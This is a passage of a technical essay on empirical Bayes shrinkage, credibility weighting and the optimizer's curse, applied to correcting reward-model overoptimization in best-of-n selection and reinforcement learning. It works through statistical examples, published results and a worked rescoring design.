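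Whether this matters depends on the loss function. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would accept a larger error for one hospital in exchange for smaller errors at others. Stein also warned that little or no improvement may be possible if the loss is the single largest error. Optimizing against a reward model is closer to that case than to a sum of squared errors, because a few large overestimates can determine which response scores highest.

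Efron and Morris's answer was the limited-translation estimator, which follows James–Stein but never moves an estimate more than a fixed number of standard errors from the player's own average. With a limit of one standard error, or .066 on the batting scale, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, much closer to his later .346. This limit loses only about 10% of the expected reduction in error. A tighter limit of 0.68 standard errors keeps 80% of the reduction and lowers the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52.

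The cap improves estimates for groups that really are unusual, but it also limits the correction for groups that were only lucky or unlucky. A statistician who uses one assumes that extreme records mostly reflect extreme ability. Thurman Munson hit .178 early on but .316 afterward, so his estimate needed the full correction, and both caps made it worse. Across all 18 players, the looser cap reduced the total error from 5.01 to about 4.5, while the tighter one raised it to about 5.8.

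*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives each experiment its own multiplier on the prior variance and uses the data to adjust it, so that a result far from the prior mean shrinks less. In a test on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, ordinary shrinkage reduced the mean absolute error by 12% compared with the raw results, and shrinkage with separate multipliers reduced it by 21%.

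### Unequal noise

The original formula gives every group the same Z, which makes little sense when some groups have far more data than others. Dividing each average by its standard error before applying the formula doesn't fix this, because every group still gets the same Z. The natural solution is to give group i its own weight, Z_i = τ²/(τ² + σ_i²), as Bühlmann and Straub did for unequal exposures.

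When caseloads differ, empirical Bayes shrinkage gives up Stein's guarantee. Morris and Lysy illustrate this with a larger set of 31 hospitals, whose caseloads ranged from 67 to 1,340 operations. One extension of the James–Stein formula lowers the expected total error whatever the true means are, but it moves the smallest hospital's result only 8% of the way to the average and the five largest hospitals' results all the way. An empirical Bayes method shrinks more sensibly, moving the smallest hospital's result 93% of the way and the largest's 44%, but its advantage depends on treating the hospitals' true means as draws from a common distribution.

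Xie, Kou and Brown proposed a way to rely less on that distribution in 2012. They kept the form of the weights but chose m and τ² to minimize an unbiased estimate of the total error,

Σ [(1 − Z_i)² × (x_i − m)² + (2Z_i − 1) × σ_i²].

Stein's unbiased risk estimate comes from the same identity as the proof of Stein's theorem, and a statistician can calculate it without knowing the true means. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution* (2018) reports that, with many groups, choosing the between-group variance τ² to minimize this estimate is optimal compared with estimating τ² by maximum likelihood or from the observed variances. *Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models* (2015) extends the model to groups with known characteristics that help predict their means.

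Unequal weights can change which group ranks first, as they did for the insurer's fleets. In another example, Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to what the age of each city's population would predict. The city with the highest raw rate was 0.293 above expectation, with a standard error of 0.304, and its estimate shrank to 0.035. The second city was 0.214 above expectation, but its standard error was only 0.039, so its estimate shrank only to 0.192 and it moved into first place.

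### Too few groups

τ² is still hard to estimate with 18 groups instead of three. For the baseball players, the normal model gives a 95% confidence interval for Z of 0 to about 0.60. The data were therefore compatible with anything from ignoring the players' own records to giving them more than half the weight. *Learning from a lot* (2017) attributes much of the excessive shrinkage in this example to a poor estimate of τ². Adding 10,000 simulated players brought the estimate much closer to the true value.

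The worst case is an estimate of exactly zero for the between-group variance, which Morris and Lysy say is common with maximum likelihood. Every group's estimate then equals the complement, and if the complement is known, the usual formula for the uncertainty also gives zero. The statistician then reports complete certainty that all the groups are the same, when there were only too few data to show a difference.

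One remedy is to average over the plausible values of τ² instead of choosing one. Morris and Lysy do this for the ten hospitals, using a flat prior on positive values of τ². The average Z is 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.22. In their calculations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true mean at least 94.5% of the time, whatever the value of τ².

Uncertainty about τ² matters most for extreme groups, since they move furthest when Z changes. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an approximate correction. For a group that is z standard errors from the complement, the variance of the estimate in units of σ² is

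Z + [2/(N − 2)] × [(1 − Z) × z]²,

where N is the number of other groups. For a baseball player with an average record, this adds nothing. For a player two standard errors above average, as Clemente was, it makes the interval about 60% wider.

### Which groups belong together

Like credibility weighting, empirical Bayes treats the groups as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets any of them apart. Morris and Lysy point out that nobody would improve estimates for hospitals by pooling them with butterfly populations and sports car sales. Under Stein's theorem, even this pooling would reduce the expected total error. But the true means would probably be so far apart that Z would be close to 1 and the reduction would be tiny.

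Pooling does more harm when the groups differ moderately. If 90 groups have a true mean of 0, 10 have a true mean of 3, and every average has a standard error of 1, then the overall mean is 0.3, the variance of the true means is 0.81, and the best common Z is 0.45. Shrinkage lowers the total error from 100 to about 45. But for the 10 groups with the higher mean, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.4, because shrinkage moves their estimates toward 0.3 and away from their true mean of 3. If the groups are raters, pooling makes the estimates of this minority's tastes less accurate.

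The overall average doesn't show this problem, but a statistician who knows which groups are different can avoid it by shrinking the 90 and the 10 separately, each toward its own average. This would reduce the expected total error to about 6. The complement can also be a regression prediction, as in Ohlsson's model of car insurance. With r fitted coefficients, including the intercept, the constant N − 3 in the formula becomes N − r − 2.

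Dividing the groups also leaves fewer of them for estimating each τ², so it helps only if the subgroups differ enough. Efron and Morris tried it on 17 error rates of a statistical test, which they had estimated by simulation and could also calculate exactly. The total error was 18.9 for the raw estimates and 10.2 when they shrank all 17 together. Shrinking them in two separate sets lowered the error only slightly further, to 9.9.

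## Why choosing the highest score favors errors

Even when estimates are unbiased, the highest one can be too high on average. An option may score highest because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, so choosing the highest score favors positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, with business decisions in mind where analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Best-of-n similarly chooses the highest-scoring of a language model's responses.

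### Three options worth nothing

Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always takes the top option and expects to get its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment grows ever more slowly as options are added, from 1.03 with four options to 1.54 with ten, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.2 with 1,000.

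The bias also occurs when the options differ in value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. k's estimate is at least as high as b's, and k's true value is at most b's, so k's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as b's. The estimates don't affect which option is b, so b's error averages zero. k's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if there is any chance of choosing wrongly.

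Real differences between the options do make the bias smaller. Smith and Winkler calculated how much smaller for three options with evenly spaced true values, but their simulation contained a mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

| Gap between neighboring true values | Average disappointment | Figure printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
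| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The curse is considerably more persistent than the original paper suggested. With a gap of 1, the choice is right 73% of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high by about half a standard deviation.

Errors do less damage when the options share them. Suppose two options have equal value and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by 1 point. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the value by half a point on average. If the two errors always go in the same direction, the average overstatement is zero. So for a reward model, only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt matter.

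In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If all the options are worth 0, no other choice would have been better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among options tested in randomized experiments, likewise distinguishes bias in the winner's estimated value from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. The best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to reduce bias or regret.

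Some corrections improve the forecast of the winner's value without improving the choice of winner. For example, an analyst can choose with one set of estimates and then value the winner with a second, independent set. The errors in the second set did not influence the choice, so they average zero for the winner. The choice may even be worse, because it uses only part of the data.

### Why a posterior mean doesn't disappoint

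Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior and ranking the options by their posterior means. If the prior is correct, the expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this as follows.

1. The analyst observes all the estimates and calculates m_i, the posterior mean of each option i. This is the average true value of that option over all the cases in which the estimates would have come out as they did.
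2. The analyst chooses the option k with the highest posterior mean. Once the estimates are known, k is fixed.
3. Among all the cases with these same estimates, the average true value of option k is m_k, by the definition of a posterior mean.
4. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so it is zero overall.

Choosing k is also at least as good on average as choosing the option with the highest raw estimate. If that option is j, its average true value given the data is m_j, which can't be higher than m_k.

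An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average when the true value stays fixed and the data vary. The person choosing, however, knows the data but not the true values. A posterior mean is conditioned on those data, so it needs no extra correction for choosing the highest score. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid as saying that a posterior distribution is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity in advance or after seeing the data.

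The proof requires the true values to vary as widely as the prior assumes. This explains how the result can hold with a very wide prior, even though the posterior means are then almost identical to the raw estimates, which are biased. When the true values do vary that widely, the options are usually so far apart that the highest estimate belongs to the best option, and choosing it leads to little disappointment. In the example with three worthless options, the correct prior has a variance of zero, so every credibility factor and every posterior mean is 0, and there is no disappointment.

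### Regressional Goodhart

In machine learning, the optimizer's curse is usually called *regressional Goodhart*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and regressional Goodhart is the version in which the measure equals the goal plus random noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) identifies this version with the optimizer's curse.

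Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula for it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. If m is the average gold score, then

expected gold score = m + Z × (proxy score − m), where Z = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

For normal variables, the expected gold score is a linear function of the proxy score, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the noise is independent of the gold score, the covariance equals Var(gold). The slope is therefore Var(gold)/Var(proxy), which is the credibility factor with Var(gold) as the between-group variance τ² and Var(noise) as the error variance σ². This means the credibility factor is also the share of an apparent gain that is real.

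*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same relation to language-model systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. The chosen change's true advantage over the average change is Z times its measured advantage. Animal breeders call this the breeder's equation, in which Z is the heritability of a trait.

If the gold score and the noise each have a variance of 1, Z is 0.5, and best-of-n gives these averages:

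| Responses sampled | Proxy score of the winner | Gold score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gold score rises with n, but by less than the proxy score, so the overstatement grows. Multiplying every proxy score by 0.5 would make the forecasts correct without changing which responses best-of-n chooses.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

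If every response has the same complement and the same positive Z, shrinkage multiplies the gap between any two scores by Z. The gaps get smaller but keep their signs, so the ranking stays the same and best-of-n chooses the same response, however overconfident the original scores were.

Shrinking every score by the same factor does change the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy depends on the score divided by the penalty coefficient β, so halving every score is equivalent to doubling β and keeps the policy closer to its reference. A developer could get the same result by changing β directly.

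For responses with a common complement, then, shrinkage can change the choice only if the weights differ. (Different complements can change it too, for instance when two responses belong to groups with different averages.) Suppose true quality has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and the reward model scores two responses:

| Response | Score | Noise variance | Z | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
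| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5/2.0 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

B has the higher raw score, but A has the higher score after shrinkage. B would need a score above 3.33 to stay ahead. A is probably the better response, but if the noise is normal and independent, B is better in about 26% of such cases.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with more options. Each of ten boxes of gold coins is labeled with an estimate of the number inside. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labeled 36, 37, 44, 45, 52, 53, 54, 56 and 60, and the error in each estimate is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. All nine contain 45 coins, so choosing the highest estimate, 60, yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labeled 50.

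Empirical Bayes can correct this choice, but whether it does depends on how the weight is estimated. The nine noisy labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5.0 for real differences, so Z is 0.07. The box labeled 60 then shrinks to 49.4, below the exact box. The James–Stein version of the weight, which shrinks less when there are few groups, is 0.30. It gives an estimate of 52.0, which puts the noisy box back above the exact one. Nine boxes are too few to determine how much to shrink.

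The ranking argument applies to linear shrinkage. When the noise is far from normal, a full posterior mean can change the order even if the noise has the same distribution for every response. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, true quality has a variance of 1 (and, say, a mean of 0), and the score is the true quality plus or minus 10, with equal probability. A score of 10.3 almost certainly means a quality of 0.3, since the alternative is 20.3. A score of −8 almost certainly means a quality of 2, so the lower-scoring response is better. The posterior mean ranks the two correctly, but the credibility formula uses only the variance of the noise, which is 100, so it gives every response a Z of about 0.01 and leaves them in the wrong order.

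### When the prior is wrong

The proof that posterior means don't disappoint depends on a correct prior, and so does the choice between A and B. B would win if the prior variance were above 2.2 instead of 0.5, or if the prior mean were above 0.74. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because it is unclear where the analyst should get these distributions. Empirical Bayes estimates them from other groups, which helps only to the extent that those groups are numerous and comparable.

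Shrinkage with too wide a prior removes only part of the optimizer's curse. With normal distributions, the remaining overestimate equals the Z used minus the correct Z, times the distance of the winner's raw score above the average. Suppose true quality has a variance of 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 1.5, but a developer believes that quality has a variance of 2 and so uses a Z of 0.57 instead of 0.25. For best-of-10, the winner's shrunken score is too high by 0.70 on average, compared with 1.63 without shrinkage. For best-of-1,000, it is too high by 1.47, so the same mistake in the prior causes a larger overestimate when there are more candidates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that priors will typically err in this direction, because a prior that expresses ignorance tends to be wider than the truth.

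Demski and Garrabrant raise a more serious problem. Trusting a Bayesian estimate makes sense only under *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the Bayesian model includes. A credibility formula allows for different amounts of random noise but includes no hypothesis that the reward model has learned to prefer flattery, so no amount of data about variances would lead to that conclusion. Exact Bayesian estimates also often require too much computation to be practical.

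They also doubt that a prior can account for the faults of proposals that were heavily optimized to look good under that same prior. This concern applies directly to reinforcement learning, because a shrunken score is still a proxy, and a policy trained on it will move toward responses whose shrunken scores are too high.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula for regressional Goodhart assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the outcome of optimization can depend entirely on whether the error is heavy-tailed. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error and examine the true quality of responses whose scores exceed a threshold.

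If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. A very high score is then far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality and a moderate error together. If the error has a thin enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of these responses instead grows without limit.

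A KL penalty doesn't remove the danger of favoring errors. When scores are heavy-tailed, then for any constant c, a policy can assign probability c/t to responses that score above t and otherwise behave almost exactly like the reference. This raises the average score by at least about c, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and no improvement in quality.

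Something similar can happen when a few responses lie in a thinly labeled region. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For 99% of responses the noise has a variance of 0.25, and for the other 1%, where labels are scarce, it has a variance of 100. All the noise is normal and unbiased. If nothing distinguishes the two groups except their scores, then:

| Score | Chance that the response is thinly labeled | Expected quality |
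|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.59 |
| 3 | 4% | 2.31 |
| 4 | 38% | 1.98 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.06 |

Best-of-10 would choose responses with an average quality of about 1.3. For best-of-1,000, the average would fall to about 0.2, because 1,000 responses usually include several with very noisy scores, and one of those nearly always gets the highest score. If the system could identify which responses had few labels, it could give them a Z of 0.01 and the rest a Z of 0.8, which would raise the best-of-1,000 average to about 2.9. This is close to the ideal case for credibility weighting, and the whole gain comes from identifying where labels are scarce.

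Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text and the larger model's scores for a chatbot's responses looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

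### When quality falls as the score rises

Equal normal noise can make the gold score disappointing, but it can't make it fall as the proxy score rises. This is true whatever the distribution of true quality. Take two possible quality levels, a and b, with a higher than b. If the noise is normal with variance σ² for every response, then observing a score x multiplies the odds of a against b by

e^((a − b)x/σ² − (a² − b²)/(2σ²)).

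This factor increases with x, so a higher score always makes the higher quality level more likely. Expected quality therefore never falls as the score rises.

Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall in their experiments and concluded that regressional Goodhart with such noise couldn't be the only cause. They attributed the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization moves the responses outside the range of the training data, where proxy and gold scores are less closely related.

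Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, because the features that produce a large error may themselves make a response worse. They also show that an unbiased error isn't enough to prevent trouble. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but most very high scores belong to middling responses. Expected quality is about 0.9 at a score of 1.5 and only 0.3 at a score of 4. (They give its limit at extreme scores as 0. It is actually 1, the highest quality that a noisy response can have.)

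A falling gold score can therefore result from some scores being much noisier than others or from systematic errors. Shrinking the noisier scores more can help with the first problem, provided the developer can tell which ones they are, but it may not help at all with systematic errors. For example, if thousands of comparisons have led a reward model to add half a point to long answers, the estimated noise is small, Z is close to 1, and almost the whole half point remains after shrinkage.

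Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of systematic error in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a randomly generated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization became stronger. The proxies contained no sampling noise, so a credibility formula would have given them a Z of 1.

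## Building credibility weights into a reward model

A credibility formula requires a count of the evidence behind each estimate. An insurer can count a fleet's car-years, but a reward model has no natural groups like fleets, and it isn't obvious how many labels on other responses should count as evidence about a new one. Counting is easy only when a pair of responses has its own score gap, as in the earlier example of three wins.

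### Three wins with a prior

Response A beat response B in all three comparisons, and maximum likelihood made the score gap d infinite. Suppose instead that, before any labels come in, gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior probability is then

3 × log sigmoid(d) − d²/2.

Its slope, 3 × (1 − sigmoid(d)) − d, is zero at d = 0.88, which gives A a 71% chance of winning the next comparison. (Averaging over all possible gaps instead of using the most probable one gives 69%. The probability that A is really the better response, meaning that the gap is above zero, is 88%.)

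| A's record | Maximum likelihood gap | Gap with the prior | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 60% |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 0.88 | 71% |
| 30 of 30 | infinite | 2.43 | 92% |
| 300 of 300 | infinite | 4.24 | 98.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 200 of 300 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 66% |

For evenly matched responses, this is roughly credibility weighting with Z = n/(n + 4/τ²), where τ² is the prior variance, so K is about 4 comparisons here. For two wins in three comparisons, the formula gives Z = 0.43, and the exact ratio of the two gaps is 0.41.

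The prior can also change which response ranks first. If a third response, C, has beaten B in 27 of 30 comparisons, maximum likelihood still ranks A first, because C's gap over B is only 2.2. With the same prior on both gaps, C leads B by 1.69 and A leads B by 0.88, so C ranks first.

The prior variance, τ², was assumed to be 1. Empirical Bayes would estimate it from many pairs, but it needs several labels on at least some of them. With one label per pair, any symmetric prior predicts that each response wins half the time, so the labels contain no information about τ². With three labels per pair, the share of unanimous pairs would rise from 25% if τ² were 0 to 38% if it were 1. One label per pair is typical, so a developer would have to collect repeated labels or pool similar pairs to estimate τ².

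### Counting labels in a linear reward head

A reward model pools pairs through shared parameters. The simplest version keeps the language model fixed and trains only a linear head, which multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. One method in *RewardUQ* puts a zero-mean normal prior on these weights. The most probable weights then minimize the loss plus a penalty on their squares, called ridge regularization.

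Ridge regularization gives each direction in feature space its own credibility factor. Choose axes so that the directions don't interact. For direction j, let x be the difference between the two responses' features and p the predicted chance that the first one wins. Summing p(1 − p)x² over all comparisons gives λ_j, which measures how much the labels reveal about that direction's weight. Near the maximum likelihood weight θ̂_j, the loss rises by about ½λ_j(θ_j − θ̂_j)². Adding the penalty ½κθ_j² and setting the derivative to zero gives

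λ_j(θ_j − θ̂_j) + κθ_j = 0, and so θ_j = [λ_j/(λ_j + κ)] × θ̂_j.

Here λ_j is the amount of evidence, and κ has the same function as K. The complement is a weight of zero, which means the feature makes no difference to quality.

Suppose κ is 10 and there are 10,000 comparisons. Nearly all of them involve responses of different lengths, so λ for length might be 2,000 and Z would be 0.995. If only 12 comparisons pair a response that states a drug dose with one that doesn't, λ might be 2.4 and Z would be 0.19. The penalty removes 81% of the estimated value of stating a dose and almost none of the estimated value of length. Because the estimates shrink by different amounts, the ranking of responses can change.

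λ is not a pure count of labels, however. If the language model represents doses on a scale ten times smaller, λ falls by a factor of 100 although the labels are the same. The penalty must also apply to the total loss. *RewardUQ* writes its training objective as the average loss plus a constant penalty, in which case doubling the number of comparisons of every kind leaves every Z unchanged. Dividing the penalty by the number of comparisons would restore the credibility interpretation.

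### When an unusual response looks familiar

Ridge regularization shrinks scores more in a thinly labeled region only if the features distinguish that region from well-labeled ones. A deep network learns features that help predict the labels and may discard other differences. It can therefore give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as familiar ones, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls *feature collapse*. For example, a reward model might represent a neat table containing an invented drug dose much like any other neat table. Thousands of labels support its scores for neat tables, so λ is large, Z is close to 1, and the table with the invented dose keeps its high score.

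In a toy experiment in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), a model with an ordinary feed-forward network stayed certain even far from its training data. A version with a constrained network came close to ideal uncertainty. The constraint requires the distance between two inputs' features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves:

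lower constant × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ upper constant × input distance.

The lower limit prevents collapse. To approximate the constraint, the researchers used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and limited how far each layer can stretch its input. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduced collapse in image classifiers, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

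Language models already have residual connections, which is somewhat reassuring. But it is hard to say how far apart two texts should be, since adding the word "not" can reverse a piece of medical advice. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal collapsed features. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives an example of networks that have the same test accuracy even though one has collapsed features.

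Results from reward models also suggest caution. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far several policies' responses were, in a reward model's hidden layer, from the average of a sample of its training examples. Policies trained with a larger β produced responses closer to this average, yet scores from separately trained reward models differed more on those responses. A response can be close to the average with few labeled examples nearby, so the result is evidence against this distance measure but not against every way of counting nearby labels. In *RewardUQ*, methods with fixed features worked much better when the features came from a model already trained to score responses than from a general language model.

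Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, built a credibility formula into a deep network. For each input, the network makes its own prediction and estimates an evidence count n. The output is

(n_prior × prior prediction + n × network's prediction) / (n_prior + n).

The count n is a fixed budget multiplied by the density of the training data near the input's features. Because the density must integrate to 1, raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, n goes to zero as almost any input is scaled up without limit, so the output approaches the prior.

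This is the closest existing mechanism to a credibility weight based on similarity, but its tests covered classification, regression and counts, not reward models. The proof also doesn't cover an unusual response that is a moderate distance from familiar responses but whose features have collapsed onto theirs. Developers choose n_prior themselves instead of estimating it from data.

### Shrinkage already in use

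Developers often train reward models with weight decay, which moves every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. In a linear head, this resembles ridge regularization and shrinks the weights most in directions with few labels. When developers train the whole network, the same parameters score familiar and unfamiliar responses, and the effect of weight decay in a region has no simple relation to the number of labels there.

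Zero is also a poor complement for a pretrained network. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) warns that shrinking its parameters toward zero can make it forget what it learned earlier. The pretrained values are a more natural complement. In practice, weight decay may hardly matter. In the common version that multiplies the decay rate by the learning rate, a decay rate of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps reduce a parameter by 0.01%.

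Other penalties act on the scores. A common one adds a multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the loss for each comparison, which centers the pair's scores on zero. It doesn't directly shrink the gap between them, since scores of 10 and −10 incur no penalty. Three wins out of three would still produce an infinite gap if each pair had its own scores.

Centering also helps when comparing separately trained reward models. Adding a constant to every score leaves the preference loss unchanged, so these models can end up with different constants. *RewardUQ* centers the scores so that these meaningless differences don't look like uncertainty. For a single reward model, the benefit is doubtful. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, raised the weight of the centering penalty from 0 to 0.1 and found that benchmark performance generally declined.

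A penalty on the gap itself would make scores less extreme, but it wouldn't act as a credibility weight if developers applied it once per comparison. With a penalty of d²/6 for each comparison, three wins in three give a gap of 0.88, and so do 300 wins in 300. More evidence never reduces the shrinkage because each new label adds another penalty, whereas a prior counts only once for each gap or parameter, however many labels there are.

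Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observed that training makes the sizes of the reward model's final feature vectors more uneven, and argued that this hurts its performance on unfamiliar data. They proposed a batch-wise sum-to-zero regularizer, which adds a multiple of the squared average score in a batch of comparisons to the loss.

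The first experiment trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. The ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on new prompts, but 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models. The regularized model agreed best with the gold standard in all four test settings, including the one with familiar prompts and responses. A small policy's gold score kept rising when it was trained with the regularized reward model, but stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary one.

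With larger reward models trained on another data set, the benefit was less clear. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle comparisons, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style. It lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, where style favors the better response, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. One would expect this pattern if the model simply relied less on style.

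A policy trained with a milder penalty wrote answers about 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, was 9.0% compared with 8.4%. The ordinary reward model in these comparisons was released by another team, so other differences in training may have contributed.

It is unclear why the regularizer works. Under Hong and colleagues' formula, it moves every score in a batch by the same amount, and a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty. Their explanation relies on a different expression, in which the penalty's effect on each response depends on that response's own score, but that expression doesn't follow from the formula. Neither version depends on how many labels support a score, so the regularizer is not designed to shrink scores more where there are fewer labels.

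### A worked design

No published reward model appears to apply credibility weights by region of behavior. Raj comes closest but groups labels by rater. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers. For each region, it estimates how much of a score gap is supported by people's labels, and it uses credibility weighting because some regions have few labels.

1. **Group the behavior.** Turn a large sample of responses, together with their prompts, into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). Cluster the embeddings into small groups within larger parent groups. One parent might be medical answers, with 40 small groups.
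2. **Compare scores with held-out labels.** In each small group, take comparisons that the reward model didn't train on and fit a slope b in P(A beats B) = sigmoid(b × (r(A) − r(B))). A slope of 1 means that the score gaps are the right size, and 0.5 means that they are twice as large as they should be.
3. **Estimate the within-group variance.** Each fitted slope has a sampling variance, which is about 2/n for n comparisons if score gaps are typically between 1.5 and 2 points.
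4. **Estimate the between-group variance.** If the 40 slopes have a variance of 0.07 and their average sampling variance is 0.03, the difference of 0.04 estimates how much the true slopes vary.
5. **Compute Z.** K is 2/0.04, or 50 comparisons, so Z = n/(n + 50).
6. **Blend with the parent's value.** The new slope is Z times the group's own slope plus 1 − Z times the parent's slope, here 0.70.
7. **Rescore the response.** If m is the average score of the responses sampled for the prompt, the new score is m + slope × (r − m).

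| Group | Held-out comparisons | Own slope | Z | Blended slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of symptoms | 800 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Tables of drug doses | 12 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Advice on a new drug | 0 | none | 0 | 0.70 |

Suppose m is 1.0, an explanation scores 2.8 and a table of doses scores 3.2. Their new scores are 2.51 and 2.33, so the explanation wins. This result depends on the 12 comparisons, because with only the parent's slope, the table would score 2.54 and narrowly win.

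A region with few training labels tends to have a low slope, because the reward model's scores there are noisier. If few labels are held out in a region, the estimate of its slope is unreliable, so the estimate moves toward the parent's. The same regions usually lack both kinds of labels, and holding labels out for the check leaves even fewer for training.

### Choosing the groups

Groups can affect best-of-n only if responses to the same prompt can fall into different groups, because a slope shared by every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged.

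Smaller groups contain more similar responses but fewer labels. With K at 50, a group of 100 comparisons has a Z of 0.67. Splitting it into ten equal groups lowers Z to 0.17 in each, unless the smaller groups differ more from one another and K falls. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the held-out labels. Drawing boundaries around regions where the scores happened to do badly would exaggerate the differences between groups and lead to too little shrinkage.

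If the parent group consists mainly of well-labeled regions, its slope will be too high for a region with few training labels. A developer could instead predict each group's slope from the density of nearby training labels and use that prediction as the complement. A new kind of response would then get a low slope because it is far from the training data, even if it has no held-out labels.

All of this depends on the embedding. If it comes from the reward model, feature collapse can put an unusual response in a familiar group and give it that group's slope. A separate embedding model would make different mistakes, which should help. Padayachy and colleagues avoid fixed group boundaries in their insurance network by retrieving the 64 most similar policies for each new one. But they warn that an encoder trained only to predict well may not preserve enough information to find useful neighbors.

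Policy training also changes which responses fall into each group, so the developer would need to label new samples and re-estimate the slopes as training continues.

### Choosing the complement

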